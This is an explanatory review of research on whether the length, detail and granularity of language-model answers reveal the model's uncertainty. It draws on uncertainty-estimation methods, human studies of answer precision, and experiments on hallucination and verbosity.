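# Does the Length or Detail of a Language Model's Answer Show How Sure It Is?

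## What length, detail and uncertainty mean here

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answer questions by writing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They usually produce an answer whether or not their training text contained the fact, and a wrong answer can read just like a right one. Someone who cannot check the answer can judge it only by how it is written, including its length, its level of detail and whether it admits doubt. Admitted doubt is the obvious sign of uncertainty. It is harder to settle whether length and detail also indicate how sure the model is, partly because people use "short", "vague" and "unsure" as if they meant the same thing.

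### Five answers to one question

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, illustrate the problem with Albert Einstein's date of birth. The right answer is 14 March 1879. Suppose a model gives the full date, or the year alone, or "Probably 10 March 1879" (their example of a hedged guess, four days out), or "I don't know", or a paragraph like this one:

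> Albert Einstein, one of the most celebrated physicists of all time, came into the world in the later part of the nineteenth century, a period of great change in science and in society, and his ideas went on to transform how people think about space and time.

| Answer | Words | Detail | Granularity of the date | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14 March 1879" | 3 | one date | day | none |
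| "1879" | 1 | one date | year | none |
| "Probably 10 March 1879" | 4 | one date | day | "probably" |
| The paragraph | 47 | his field, fame and influence | a few decades | none |
| "I don't know" | 3 | none | none | complete |

*Answer length* is the number of words or tokens in the answer the user sees. It excludes the *reasoning trace*, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, which users often see only in summary or not at all. A model can write pages of reasoning and then answer "1879". Length is the easiest of these properties to measure, but it can't distinguish a precise answer such as "14 March 1879" from "I don't know", since both are three words long.

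*Detail* is how much particular information an answer gives, such as names, dates, figures and separate facts. *Granularity* is how fine or coarse a single claim is. For example, "14 March 1879" is finer than "1879", which is finer than "the 19th century". *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an automatic measure of granularity, illustrates the difference with the sentence "The skateboarder won the competition". Adding that he also set a record gives more detail, but "the skateboarder" is still just as coarse. Replacing "the skateboarder" with "Tony Hawk" makes the description finer. The Einstein paragraph is like the longer skateboarder sentence, because it gives many facts related to a date but never states the date precisely.

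A short answer can therefore be precise or vague, and a long answer can be vague too. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) describes a model that was asked for the size of a dataset and replied "It is very large", when the right answer was 3029.

Length carries some information about an answer's granularity, but it is a poor substitute for measuring it. Ellinger and colleagues took sets of correct short-phrase answers to the same question at different levels of granularity. Word count put 51.5% of pairs in the right order, when chance would give 50%. For example, "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist" run from fine to coarse but have two, three and two words. Length tracks granularity more closely in models' full-sentence answers. When Ellinger and Groh had two people judge which of two answers was finer, word count matched the judgements with a kappa of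 0.38 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Granuscore, which was built to measure granularity, reached 0.26.

*Hedging* means stating doubt in words, such as "I think" or "probably", without changing the claim itself. Ellinger and Groh point out that a reader of "Probably 10 March 1879" therefore cannot tell whether the doubt covers the day, the month or the year. The answer "1879" contains no word of doubt, but it makes clear that only the year is being claimed. However, a model certain of the full date might also say "1879", for brevity or because the question seemed to want a year. *Abstention* means declining to answer, which removes the risk of a wrong date but also withholds the year.

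### What it means for a model to be unsure

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one of the likelier tokens with some randomness. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries. *Model uncertainty* is how divided the model is between conflicting answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", with no sign of doubt in any single reply. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

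A model can be unsure of a claim at one level of detail and sure of it at another. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958, which is the correct year. The model was unsure of the day but apparently quite sure of the year, so describing it only as "unsure" would be inaccurate.

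Nobody can observe uncertainty directly in the text of one answer. Researchers estimate it in three main ways.

**Token probabilities.** The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the question and the tokens before it:

p(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(t_T)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of three tokens scores 0.73 and an answer of thirty scores 0.04, even though the model was equally certain at each step. Researchers therefore usually take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 for both answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this correction as standard practice, meant to stop longer outputs from looking less certain just because they are longer. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy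 deep learning* (2026) still describes such scores as biased by length, and adds that they mix doubt about the meaning with doubt about the wording. Both faults matter here. A finding that longer answers are less certain tells us little if the measure of certainty itself depends on length.

Researchers measure **agreement among repeated samples** by asking a model the same question several times and counting how often each answer appears. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) measures confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer. For example, a model asked five times for Einstein's date of birth might answer 14 March 1879 twice, and 10 March, 2 April and 14 May 1879 once each. Its confidence would be 2/5, or 0.4, in the day and month, and 5/5 in the year.

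Counting requires a rule for when two answers are the same. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of probability in each group. Entropy is zero when every sample means the same thing and rises as the samples spread across more meanings. The method can count a difference in detail as uncertainty, as one of their own examples shows. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date implies the year but the year does not imply the full date, so the procedure put the answers in separate groups even though they did not conflict.

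**Self-assessment.** The model can rate its own answer by stating a number, such as "80% sure", or by judging a proposed answer true or false. In the second case, the score is the probability it gives to "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called that score P(True). They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before any particular answer is proposed.

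The three estimates can disagree, and each depends on how the researcher measures it. For example, in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) saw the average token score for identical answers go from 0.15 to 0.73 when they changed the text before the answer.

A model may also give different answers because the question is unclear. "Who won the final?" has many right answers until someone names the sport and the year. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish this *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the input, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More training data or a search could reduce epistemic uncertainty. Einstein's birthday is a simple example because it involves only epistemic uncertainty.

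### Unsure is not the same as wrong

Uncertainty depends on how much the model's answers differ from one another, not on whether they are wrong. In the five imaginary tries above, the model was unsure of the day, but two of its answers were still right.

The opposite case, in which a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, causes more trouble. Farquhar and colleagues separate arbitrary errors, which change from one try to the next, from errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. Sampling can expose only the arbitrary ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the repeated ones. They drew fifteen random samples per question, plus the model's default answer, and called an error *self-consistent* if all sixteen answers had the same wrong meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much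 rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Sampling-based methods did about as well as guessing at telling self-consistent errors from right answers, which is nearly inevitable because they treat agreement as the sign of a right answer. Token probabilities and self-assessment were also much less effective on these errors.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, describe how associations learned in training can lead a model to a wrong answer. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of Honolulu. To see how common such errors are, they blocked the flow of information inside the model from the subject's name and measured how far its predictions shifted. A large shift meant that the answer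 depended on something the model had learned about the subject. For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 wrong answers were of this kind, and inside the model they looked much like correct recall. The share depends on the researchers' cutoff for a "large" shift, but the resemblance also appeared in other measurements that they had not used to sort the answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents errors that models make with high certainty even when they have the right answer available.

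This limits what length or detail could show. Even if a model's answers became less specific exactly as its uncertainty increased, "Chicago" would still be short, specific and unhedged. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes". They propose a standard of *faithful uncertainty*, which means hedging that matches the model's own uncertainty about that particular answer. A model can meet this standard and still be wrong.

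### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy on average. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias illustrate the difference with a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to decide which answers to check, because they are all the same.

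The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, there are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. For the model that always reports 60%, every pair is a tie, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

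AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If all five scores are halved, the AUROC is still 0.83, although average confidence drops from 66% to 33% while accuracy stays at 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this a weakness of AUROC, since people who use a model need numbers they can take at face value. But it makes AUROC convenient for studying length. An answer's length is not a percentage, so its calibration can't be measured until someone works out what accuracy corresponds to each length. Without that step, researchers can still rank answers by length and test whether shorter ones are right more often, or whether repeated samples agree on them more often.

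### Three questions and three views

Does the length or detail of a model's answers change as the model becomes less sure? If so, can a reader use that change, given that the reader normally sees only one answer and doesn't know how the same model would have written if it were certain? And can developers make the change dependable, for example by training models to give less specific answers when in doubt? This matters most for *long-tail questions*, which concern things rarely mentioned in the training data. If length, detail and hedging all stay the same on these questions, the result is *silent degradation*, a drop in quality that readers can't detect from the answers themselves.

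Researchers disagree most sharply about whether length or detail shows how sure a model is at all. One view is that an unsure model gives a shorter or less specific answer, as people do. Yona, Aharoni and Geva give the example of someone who knows their own son's full date of birth but perhaps only the decade of a celebrity's. A second view is that an unsure model says more, padding its answer with repetition, ambiguity or lists when a concise one would do, which Zhang and colleagues call *verbosity compensation*. A third view is that length and detail depend on other causes, including the wording of the question. Ellinger and colleagues observed that wrong answers often simply keep the question's level of detail.

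## The view that an unsure model says less

People who are unsure of a fact often give a vaguer answer, and their listeners usually understand why. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so we can reasonably expect them to do the same to some extent. The evidence for this is much better in people than in models.

### What a listener infers from a vague answer

The philosopher Paul Grice explained the listener's reasoning in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in a conversation normally cooperate towards a shared purpose, and that they expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under the first maxim of *quantity*, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires. Under the maxims of *quality*, they should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for.

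Sometimes a speaker can't give enough information without saying something he lacks evidence for. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and both know that one of them wants to visit a friend if it isn't too far out of the way. She asks where the friend lives, and her companion replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." He knows this is too vague for planning a route, and he shows no sign of refusing to help. The only remaining explanation is that he lacks the evidence to be more exact, so she concludes that he doesn't know which town the friend lives in. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning a *conversational implicature*.

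The listener infers that the speaker is unsure from how unspecific the reply is, rather than from its length, since naming a town would have taken fewer words. The listener must also rule out other reasons for saying little. Grice imagines a tutor who writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The tutor must know more than that, so the reader concludes that he thinks the student is no good at philosophy. The tutor says little because he is reluctant to state his opinion, though he may be entirely sure of it. Grice also noticed that a speaker who volunteers too many assurances can make a listener doubt that he is as certain as he claims.

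### How people choose their precision

Grice worked from invented examples, but psychologists later measured how people choose between a precise answer and a safe one. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one study, they told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Ninety per cent preferred the first, although only the second contains the right number. A speaker who always gives a safe range is therefore likely to disappoint most listeners.

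Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, then studied the people who give the estimates. They asked 44 students at the University of Chicago to answer 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation. Each question came with four to six scales, from coarse to fine. For a historical date, a student could mark a century, a decade or a single year, among other widths. The coarsest scale covered the whole range, so an answer on it was always right. The results for the others show how well the students matched their precision to their knowledge:

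| Scale | Right when students chose this scale | Right if they had used it for every question |
|---|---|---|
| Second coarsest | 51% | 67% |
| Third | 37% | 43% |
| Fourth | 46% | 24% |
| Fifth | 55% | 13% |
| Finest | 56% | 5% |

If the students had answered every question on the finest scale, they would have been right 5% of the time. When they chose that scale themselves, they were right 56% of the time, because they kept it mostly for questions they could answer. Accuracy varied fairly little across the scales, as one would expect if people give coarser answers to make up for what they don't know.

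However, they did not make their answers nearly vague enough to be safe. Yaniv and Foster asked a second group for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, and only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the typical person would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. An estimate of 200–260 million for the population of the United States would become a range more than a billion wide. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people avoid such answers because they are useless in conversation. They add that listeners notice a vague answer at once but may discover a wrong one only later, if at all.

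Wider ranges still tended to go with larger errors. Across each person's answers, the correlation between range width and error size averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the group. Part of this must come from the mix of questions, since a guess at Everest's height in feet will have both a wider range and a larger error than a guess at a date. The students' choice of scale is better evidence that they answered more precisely when they knew more.

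Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, tested whether confidence determines the grain size, or granularity, that people choose for an answer. Forty students at the University of Haifa answered 40 questions about quantities, giving two ranges for each question, with widths set by the researchers. For the fall of the Berlin Wall, for example, they gave a two-year range and a ten-year range. They then chose which range they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

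The students chose the finer answer 41% of the time, and it was right in 50% of those cases. When they chose the coarser answer, their finer one would have been right only 21% of the time. Overall, 59% of the answers they chose were right, compared with 32% if they had always given the finer answer and 75% if they had always given the coarser one.

In a second experiment, 32 students also rated how likely each answer was to be right. Their confidence in the finer answer alone predicted 81% of their choices. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, roughly equivalent to an AUROC of 0.75.

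Goldsmith and colleagues thought that people might be following a simple rule: give the finest answer whose chance of being right passes some minimum. Suppose someone is 40% sure of Einstein's birthday and 95% sure of the year. With a minimum of 80%, they would say "1879". The alternative is that people weigh up what they stand to gain or lose from each answer. To compare the two explanations, the researchers ran a third experiment in which answers earned or lost money. A right coarse answer earned one shekel and any wrong answer cost one. A right fine answer earned two shekels on half the questions and five on the other half. If p is the chance that the fine answer is right and q the chance that the coarse one is, the expected earnings on a five-shekel question are:

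fine answer: 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1

coarse answer: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

The fine answer was the better bet whenever a student's confidence in it, p, was more than a third of their confidence in the coarse answer, q. A student who was 40% sure of the fine answer and 90% sure of the coarse one should have given the fine one. On the two-shekel questions, p had to be more than two-thirds of q.

The students did give the fine answer more often when it paid more, on 29% of the five-shekel questions and 19% of the two-shekel ones. Their fine answers were right 45% of the time on the five-shekel questions and 65% of the time on the two-shekel ones. But they seem to have responded to the money by lowering their minimum confidence, from about 74% to about 58%, without comparing the two bets. The minimum-confidence rule fitted about 90% of their choices, and the comparison of earnings fitted 76%.

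A choice between two fixed widths can't show what people do when neither is suitable. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let 24 students answer with any range they liked, aiming to be as helpful as possible to a friend. Half of the 40 questions were moderately hard and half were very hard. If the students had held to one minimum level of confidence, they would have widened their ranges on the very hard questions until they reached it. They gave wider ranges when they were less sure, but often not wide enough to reach that minimum. On the moderately hard questions, their confidence averaged 71% and they were right 63% of the time. On the very hard ones, their confidence averaged 60% and they were right 37% of the time. Ackerman and Goldsmith estimated each student's minimum from the pattern of their ratings, and 45% of answers to the very hard questions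 fell below it, against 27% for the moderately hard ones.

They explain this with a second limit, on how vague an answer can be before it sounds ridiculous. Someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out might be safe only with "sometime between 1880 and 1970". People instead give a narrower range that they don't much believe. Ackerman and Goldsmith's results also suggest that people in this position prefer to say "don't know" if they can. People therefore resort to less precise answers most dependably when they know part of the answer, and can be too precise when they know almost nothing but feel obliged to reply.

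Fading memory has a similar effect to partial knowledge. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a study by Fisher in which people recalled a filmed robbery either soon afterwards or 40 days later. Both groups made the same number of statements, and about 90% of what they said was right, but the later statements were less precise, a change that a count of statements would not have shown. In *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time* (2005), Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky gave 72 students a fictitious police interview to read and tested them immediately, a day later or a week later. When the students could choose between an exact figure and a range, their accuracy fell more slowly than when they had to be exact, and it was stable between a day and a week.

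### Why a model might do the same

One reason an unsure model might say less is that it imitates human writing. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of human text. If writers are vague about things that nobody knows well, the model can learn to be vague about them too. For instance, biographies of minor medieval figures often give only a century of birth, and a model that reproduces this pattern will be imprecise on a subject where it probably has little information.

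However, the model imitates the writer's uncertainty, which may differ from its own. For example, the biographer of a little-known modern chemist has looked up her full date of birth. The model may not have retained that date, but it has seen thousands of similar biographies that give a full date, so imitation encourages a precise guess. Ellinger and Groh note that models' guesses are often highly specific, naming a day or a city when the model's predictions reliably support only a year or a country.

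The other possible reason is *fine-tuning*, the later stage in which developers train the model on a smaller set of examples of how to respond. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argued in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that what a model does when it doesn't know an answer depends on the *unfamiliar* examples in this set, which involve facts the model did not learn in pretraining.

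Suppose the fine-tuning data include the birthplaces of Einstein and of an obscure village mayor. The model already associates Einstein with Ulm, so training teaches it to use that association. Nothing it has learned connects the mayor with any town. It can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of response goes with questions like this one, such as a confidently stated town. Since the question itself gives no help, the same response pattern has to serve for every unfamiliar example. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as:

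P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the response that the developers supplied for example i, and L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that response. Suppose half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice examples have the answer B and half have C. A model that gives A, B, C and D equal probability has an average loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If it splits the probability equally between B and C, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the split between B and C, and Kang and colleagues propose that the model defaults to it when a user later asks something unfamiliar.

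They tested this case with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. When the answers to the unfamiliar examples were spread evenly over the four letters, the predictions moved towards an even spread instead.

The researchers then used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. A model fine-tuned on the true answers gave wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels without matching them to unfamiliar examples, the model abstained no more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

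Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, had similar effects. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a guess with probability p of being right earned 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, on average. When they also took away 3 points for "I don't know", guessing scored higher on average for any p above 0, and the model guessed. When "I don't know" scored 0, abstaining was better for any p below 0.6, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

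Answers that are only a letter or a short phrase can't vary much in detail, so the experiments on longer texts are more relevant to the view that an unsure model says less. In these, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models to write biographies and plot summaries. On their account, a model should write shorter, less detailed answers about unfamiliar subjects if its fine-tuning texts left out what it didn't know. If those texts included many details it didn't know, its answers should stay detailed and become less accurate.

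After ordinary fine-tuning, the model stated fewer true facts and more false ones on less familiar subjects, but in the examples that Kang and colleagues print, it gave about as much detail as before. It summarized *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, as the story of a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The answers became less informative only when the researchers used reinforcement learning with a scoring model built to avoid overrating unfamiliar claims. The model then described the show as "a series of short films featuring puppets", which is vaguer but much closer to the truth. With this training, the share of true facts rose from 45% to 80% in plot summaries and from 47% to 64% in biographies.

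These results support the view only if the developers' training favoured saying less about unfamiliar subjects. They also come from one small model that is now three years old. Kang and colleagues left open what happens when a model can partly answer a question, which is when people most reliably give coarser answers. More recently, Ellinger and Groh studied partial knowledge by fine-tuning four newer models to be only as specific as each model's knowledge seemed to support. All four then gave coarser answers more often when confidence was low. This confirms that fine-tuning can produce the habit, though the study did not test the blind-guess mechanism.

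### What should follow if the view is right

If unsure models say less, a model's answers to similar questions should become less specific as its repeated samples disagree more, and should include only the details on which the samples agree. ChatGPT should then have answered "1958" when asked for Mark Bils's date of birth. It gave conflicting full dates instead, which counts against the view.

Accuracy should also be about the same for coarse and precise answers, as it was for the Chicago students, because the model would be precise only where it had grounds to be. When the subject is unfamiliar, short answers need not get shorter, but long ones should contain fewer separate facts.

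The main weakness of the view is its assumption that speakers are aware of the gaps in their knowledge and choose their words accordingly. Grice's traveller has to suppose this of her companion to infer that he doesn't know the town. Goldsmith and colleagues distinguish *monitoring*, which is judging how likely an answer is to be right, from *control*, which is using that judgement to decide what to say. A model could have monitoring without control. In the TriviaQA experiments, Kang and colleagues started from the same pretrained model each time, and whether it guessed or abstained on unfamiliar questions depended on the labels they had chosen.

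A defender of the view could reply that if a model's answers became vaguer whenever its uncertainty rose, the vagueness would be useful evidence even if the model didn't choose its words. People can use a barometer to predict the weather in the same way. That is true, but the reply gives up the argument from human conversation. Listeners can rely on a habit that most people share, whereas a model's habits depend on how its developers trained it, so someone would have to check each model separately.

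## The view that an unsure model says more

People also talk more when they are unsure. A student who has forgotten a date may repeat the question, mention several possibilities and add facts that nobody asked for. Researchers have found that longer text is also associated with doubt or error in three kinds of language model writing: short answers that are longer than they should be, biographies written to a length the user requested, and reasoning traces. The extra words have a different cause in each case, so the results can't simply be combined.

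### Padding in short answers

Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long, and told them to answer as concisely as possible. They define *verbosity compensation* as giving a response that could be shortened without losing information when told to be concise. To make this easy to measure, they counted every answer longer than three tokens as verbose.

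In four of the five datasets, the model had to find the answer in a text that came with the question, such as a research paper, a set of encyclopedia articles or a whole book. The fifth used exam questions from MMLU and gave the multiple-choice options as hints. Most of the study is therefore about models that are unsure what a document says, which may differ from being unsure of a fact learned in training.

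Zhang and colleagues read the verbose answers that were not fully right, from six combinations of model and dataset, and sorted them into five types:

- **Ambiguity**, as in "It is very large" for the size of a dataset.
- **Repeating the question.** Asked whether the plant genus Dracula or Pistacia has more species, a model replied "Pistacia has more species". The answer was Dracula.
- **Enumeration.** Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear in a story, a model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit". They were bunny costumes.
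- **Extra detail.** Asked who ran the fastest 40-yard dash in American football's NFL, a model replied "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds". The dataset's answer was Jakeem Grant.
- **Extra formatting**, such as quotation marks around the answer.

The three-token limit is cruder than the definition. "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" counts as verbose, but nobody could remove the time without losing information.

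About a third of all answers were verbose. The share was 14% for Llama 3 70B and 29% for GPT-4o. (The 50% that the study's summary gives for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on one dataset, NarrativeQA.) To compare accuracy, Zhang and colleagues used *recall*, the share of the right answer's words that appear in the model's answer. These are the averages for the 14 models:

| Dataset | Source of the answer | Recall, concise answers | Recall, verbose answers |
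|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | a research paper | 63% | 42% |
| LongBench | several articles | 51% | 42% |
| NarrativeQA | a book or film script | 39% | 30% |
| NQ30 | one of 30 documents | 55% | 45% |
| MMLU | exam knowledge, with hints | 66% | 53% |

The gap averaged 12 percentage points, and concise answers scored higher in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. Adding words can raise recall but never lower it, so if anything the measure favours verbose answers. In one exception, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 9 points higher on NarrativeQA when it was verbose.

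The extra words rarely supplied a right answer that the model had not already given. When the researchers cut off Llama 3 8B's verbose answers to Qasper questions after four tokens, recall fell only from 45% to 43%.

They then tested whether the verbose answers were also the uncertain ones. For three open models they used *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the length-corrected probability described earlier. Perplexity is 1.11 if every token has probability 0.9, and 2 if every token has probability 0.5. Because it corrects for length, longer answers don't automatically score higher. For one closed model, they instead measured how much repeated samples differed. Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four models, most sharply at around three tokens.

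Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the first token. One of their examples is a Qasper question about the average length of some sentences, to which the right answer is 15.5. Llama 3 8B gave these probabilities to the first token of its answer:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Average" | 0.48 |
| a quotation mark | 0.29 |
| "15" | 0.18 |
| "9" | 0.03 |
| "average" | 0.02 |

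No number had a high probability, so the model began with "Average", which didn't commit it to any number. Grammar required more words after that, and the full answer was "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". When the researchers asked the same model how many people a study had used to measure user satisfaction, it gave "34" a probability of 0.98 and correctly answered "34,432 users". On this account, the extra words follow from the uninformative first word, and the model doesn't add them to cover its doubt.

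This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few examples from one small model. Zhang and colleagues did not report changing the first token to see whether the length of the answer changed with it. The example also shows why perplexity can mislead, since much of the measured uncertainty was about wording. "Average", "average" and the quotation mark shared 79% of the probability, and they were different ways to begin rather than conflicting answers. Among the numbers, "15" was five times as likely as "9" and was the right start.

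The padding was useful in practice, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues had Mistral 7B, a small and cheap model, answer first, and sent the question to GPT-4o if the answer was longer than three tokens. For the same cost, this gave more accurate answers than choosing questions at random. It also did better than sending on the questions whose answers had the highest perplexity. The concise and verbose answers were mostly to different questions, so length may only have picked out the hard ones, but that is enough for deciding which answers to check.

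The pattern also appeared in longer text. The researchers asked two Llama 3 models to plan trips through several cities, using fewer than ten words for each step, and counted a plan as verbose if any step broke the limit. Llama 3 8B scored 15% on concise plans and 4% on verbose ones, and the 70B model scored 22% and 5%. This comparison is less convincing than the one for short answers, because a model has more chances to break the limit and to make a mistake when a trip has more cities.

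All 14 models date from 2023 and 2024, and the strongest, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. To predict whether the habit would fade in better models, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's accuracy gap, relative to its overall accuracy, with its rating on a public leaderboard. Higher-rated models had somewhat smaller gaps on two datasets (correlations of −0.34 and −0.33) and about the same gaps on the other three. With only 14 models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance. The workshop version of the study, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that the gap does not naturally shrink as models become more capable.

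Newer models still say more than they need to. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measured excess length in 57 models on prompts that call for a brief reply and found a slight upward trend with release date. But it did not measure the models' uncertainty, so its results don't show that doubt causes the extra length. When models reply at length to unclear prompts, the paper attributes this to a general tendency to offer help rather than to missing knowledge.

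### Length that the user requests

A model may also say more because someone asked it to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, varying only the requested length, from about 100 to about 500 words. They also asked for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus.

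To score the texts, they had a language model split them into short statements, each containing one piece of information. Another model compared every statement with a Wikipedia page, and any statement the page did not support was then checked against Google results. On a sample of 786 statements, the results matched the majority judgment of three human checkers 89% of the time.

In biographies of 100 words, the checks supported 94.5% of the facts. The share fell to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. These declines look small because each percentage is an average over the whole text. If each 100 words contains the same number of facts, and the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, then only about 89.5% of the facts in the other 400 words would be right. The added facts would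 be wrong almost twice as often as those in the first 100 words.

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations. One was that errors spread: after one false statement, the model adds others that fit it. They tested this by marking each fact 0 if supported and 1 if not, and calculating how far errors at one position went with errors *k* facts later:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

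Here x_t is the mark for fact *t*, and x̄ is the average mark. The result is near zero if errors at that distance are unrelated. It was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. After an error, the next fact was therefore slightly more likely to be wrong, but this effect did not continue throughout the text. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

The researchers also planted errors. They took the first sentence of each biography, made it false and had the model continue from there. For example, they moved Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. These are the shares of supported facts:

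| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on what followed. However, a birth date that is wrong by a year has little bearing on the rest of a biography, whereas a false profession or nationality might affect it more. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that hallucinations do snowball, and faster in bigger models, so the finding may not hold for every model or kind of error.

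Another possible explanation was that models become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for a biography in two sections, the second always a 200-word account of the person's career. They varied the first section, on early life or personal life, from about 100 to 500 words. The career section stayed about 92.5% accurate in every case.

The remaining explanation was what the researchers call *facts exhaustion*. A model can write a short biography using the facts it knows most reliably, but to write a long one it has to add others that it is less sure of. To test this, the researchers compared two ways of getting the same amount of text on the same two topics. In one, the model wrote 400 words on early life and, separately, 400 words on career. In the other, it wrote 200 words on each topic in a single response, and did this twice with the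 topics in a different order. The first arrangement required the model to go deeper into each topic. Accuracy was 86.0% in the first arrangement and 88.3% in the second. Other pairs of topics gave gaps of up to 2.9 points.

For example, their 100-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, said he was chief justice of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. The 200-word version added a sentence that wrongly said he rose to the post in 2009.

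Facts exhaustion is the best supported of the three explanations, although Zhao and colleagues did not measure the model's uncertainty about any fact. They tested it only on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The scoring could also exaggerate the decline, because the facts in a longer text are likely to be more obscure, and true but obscure facts are harder to find on Wikipedia or in search results.

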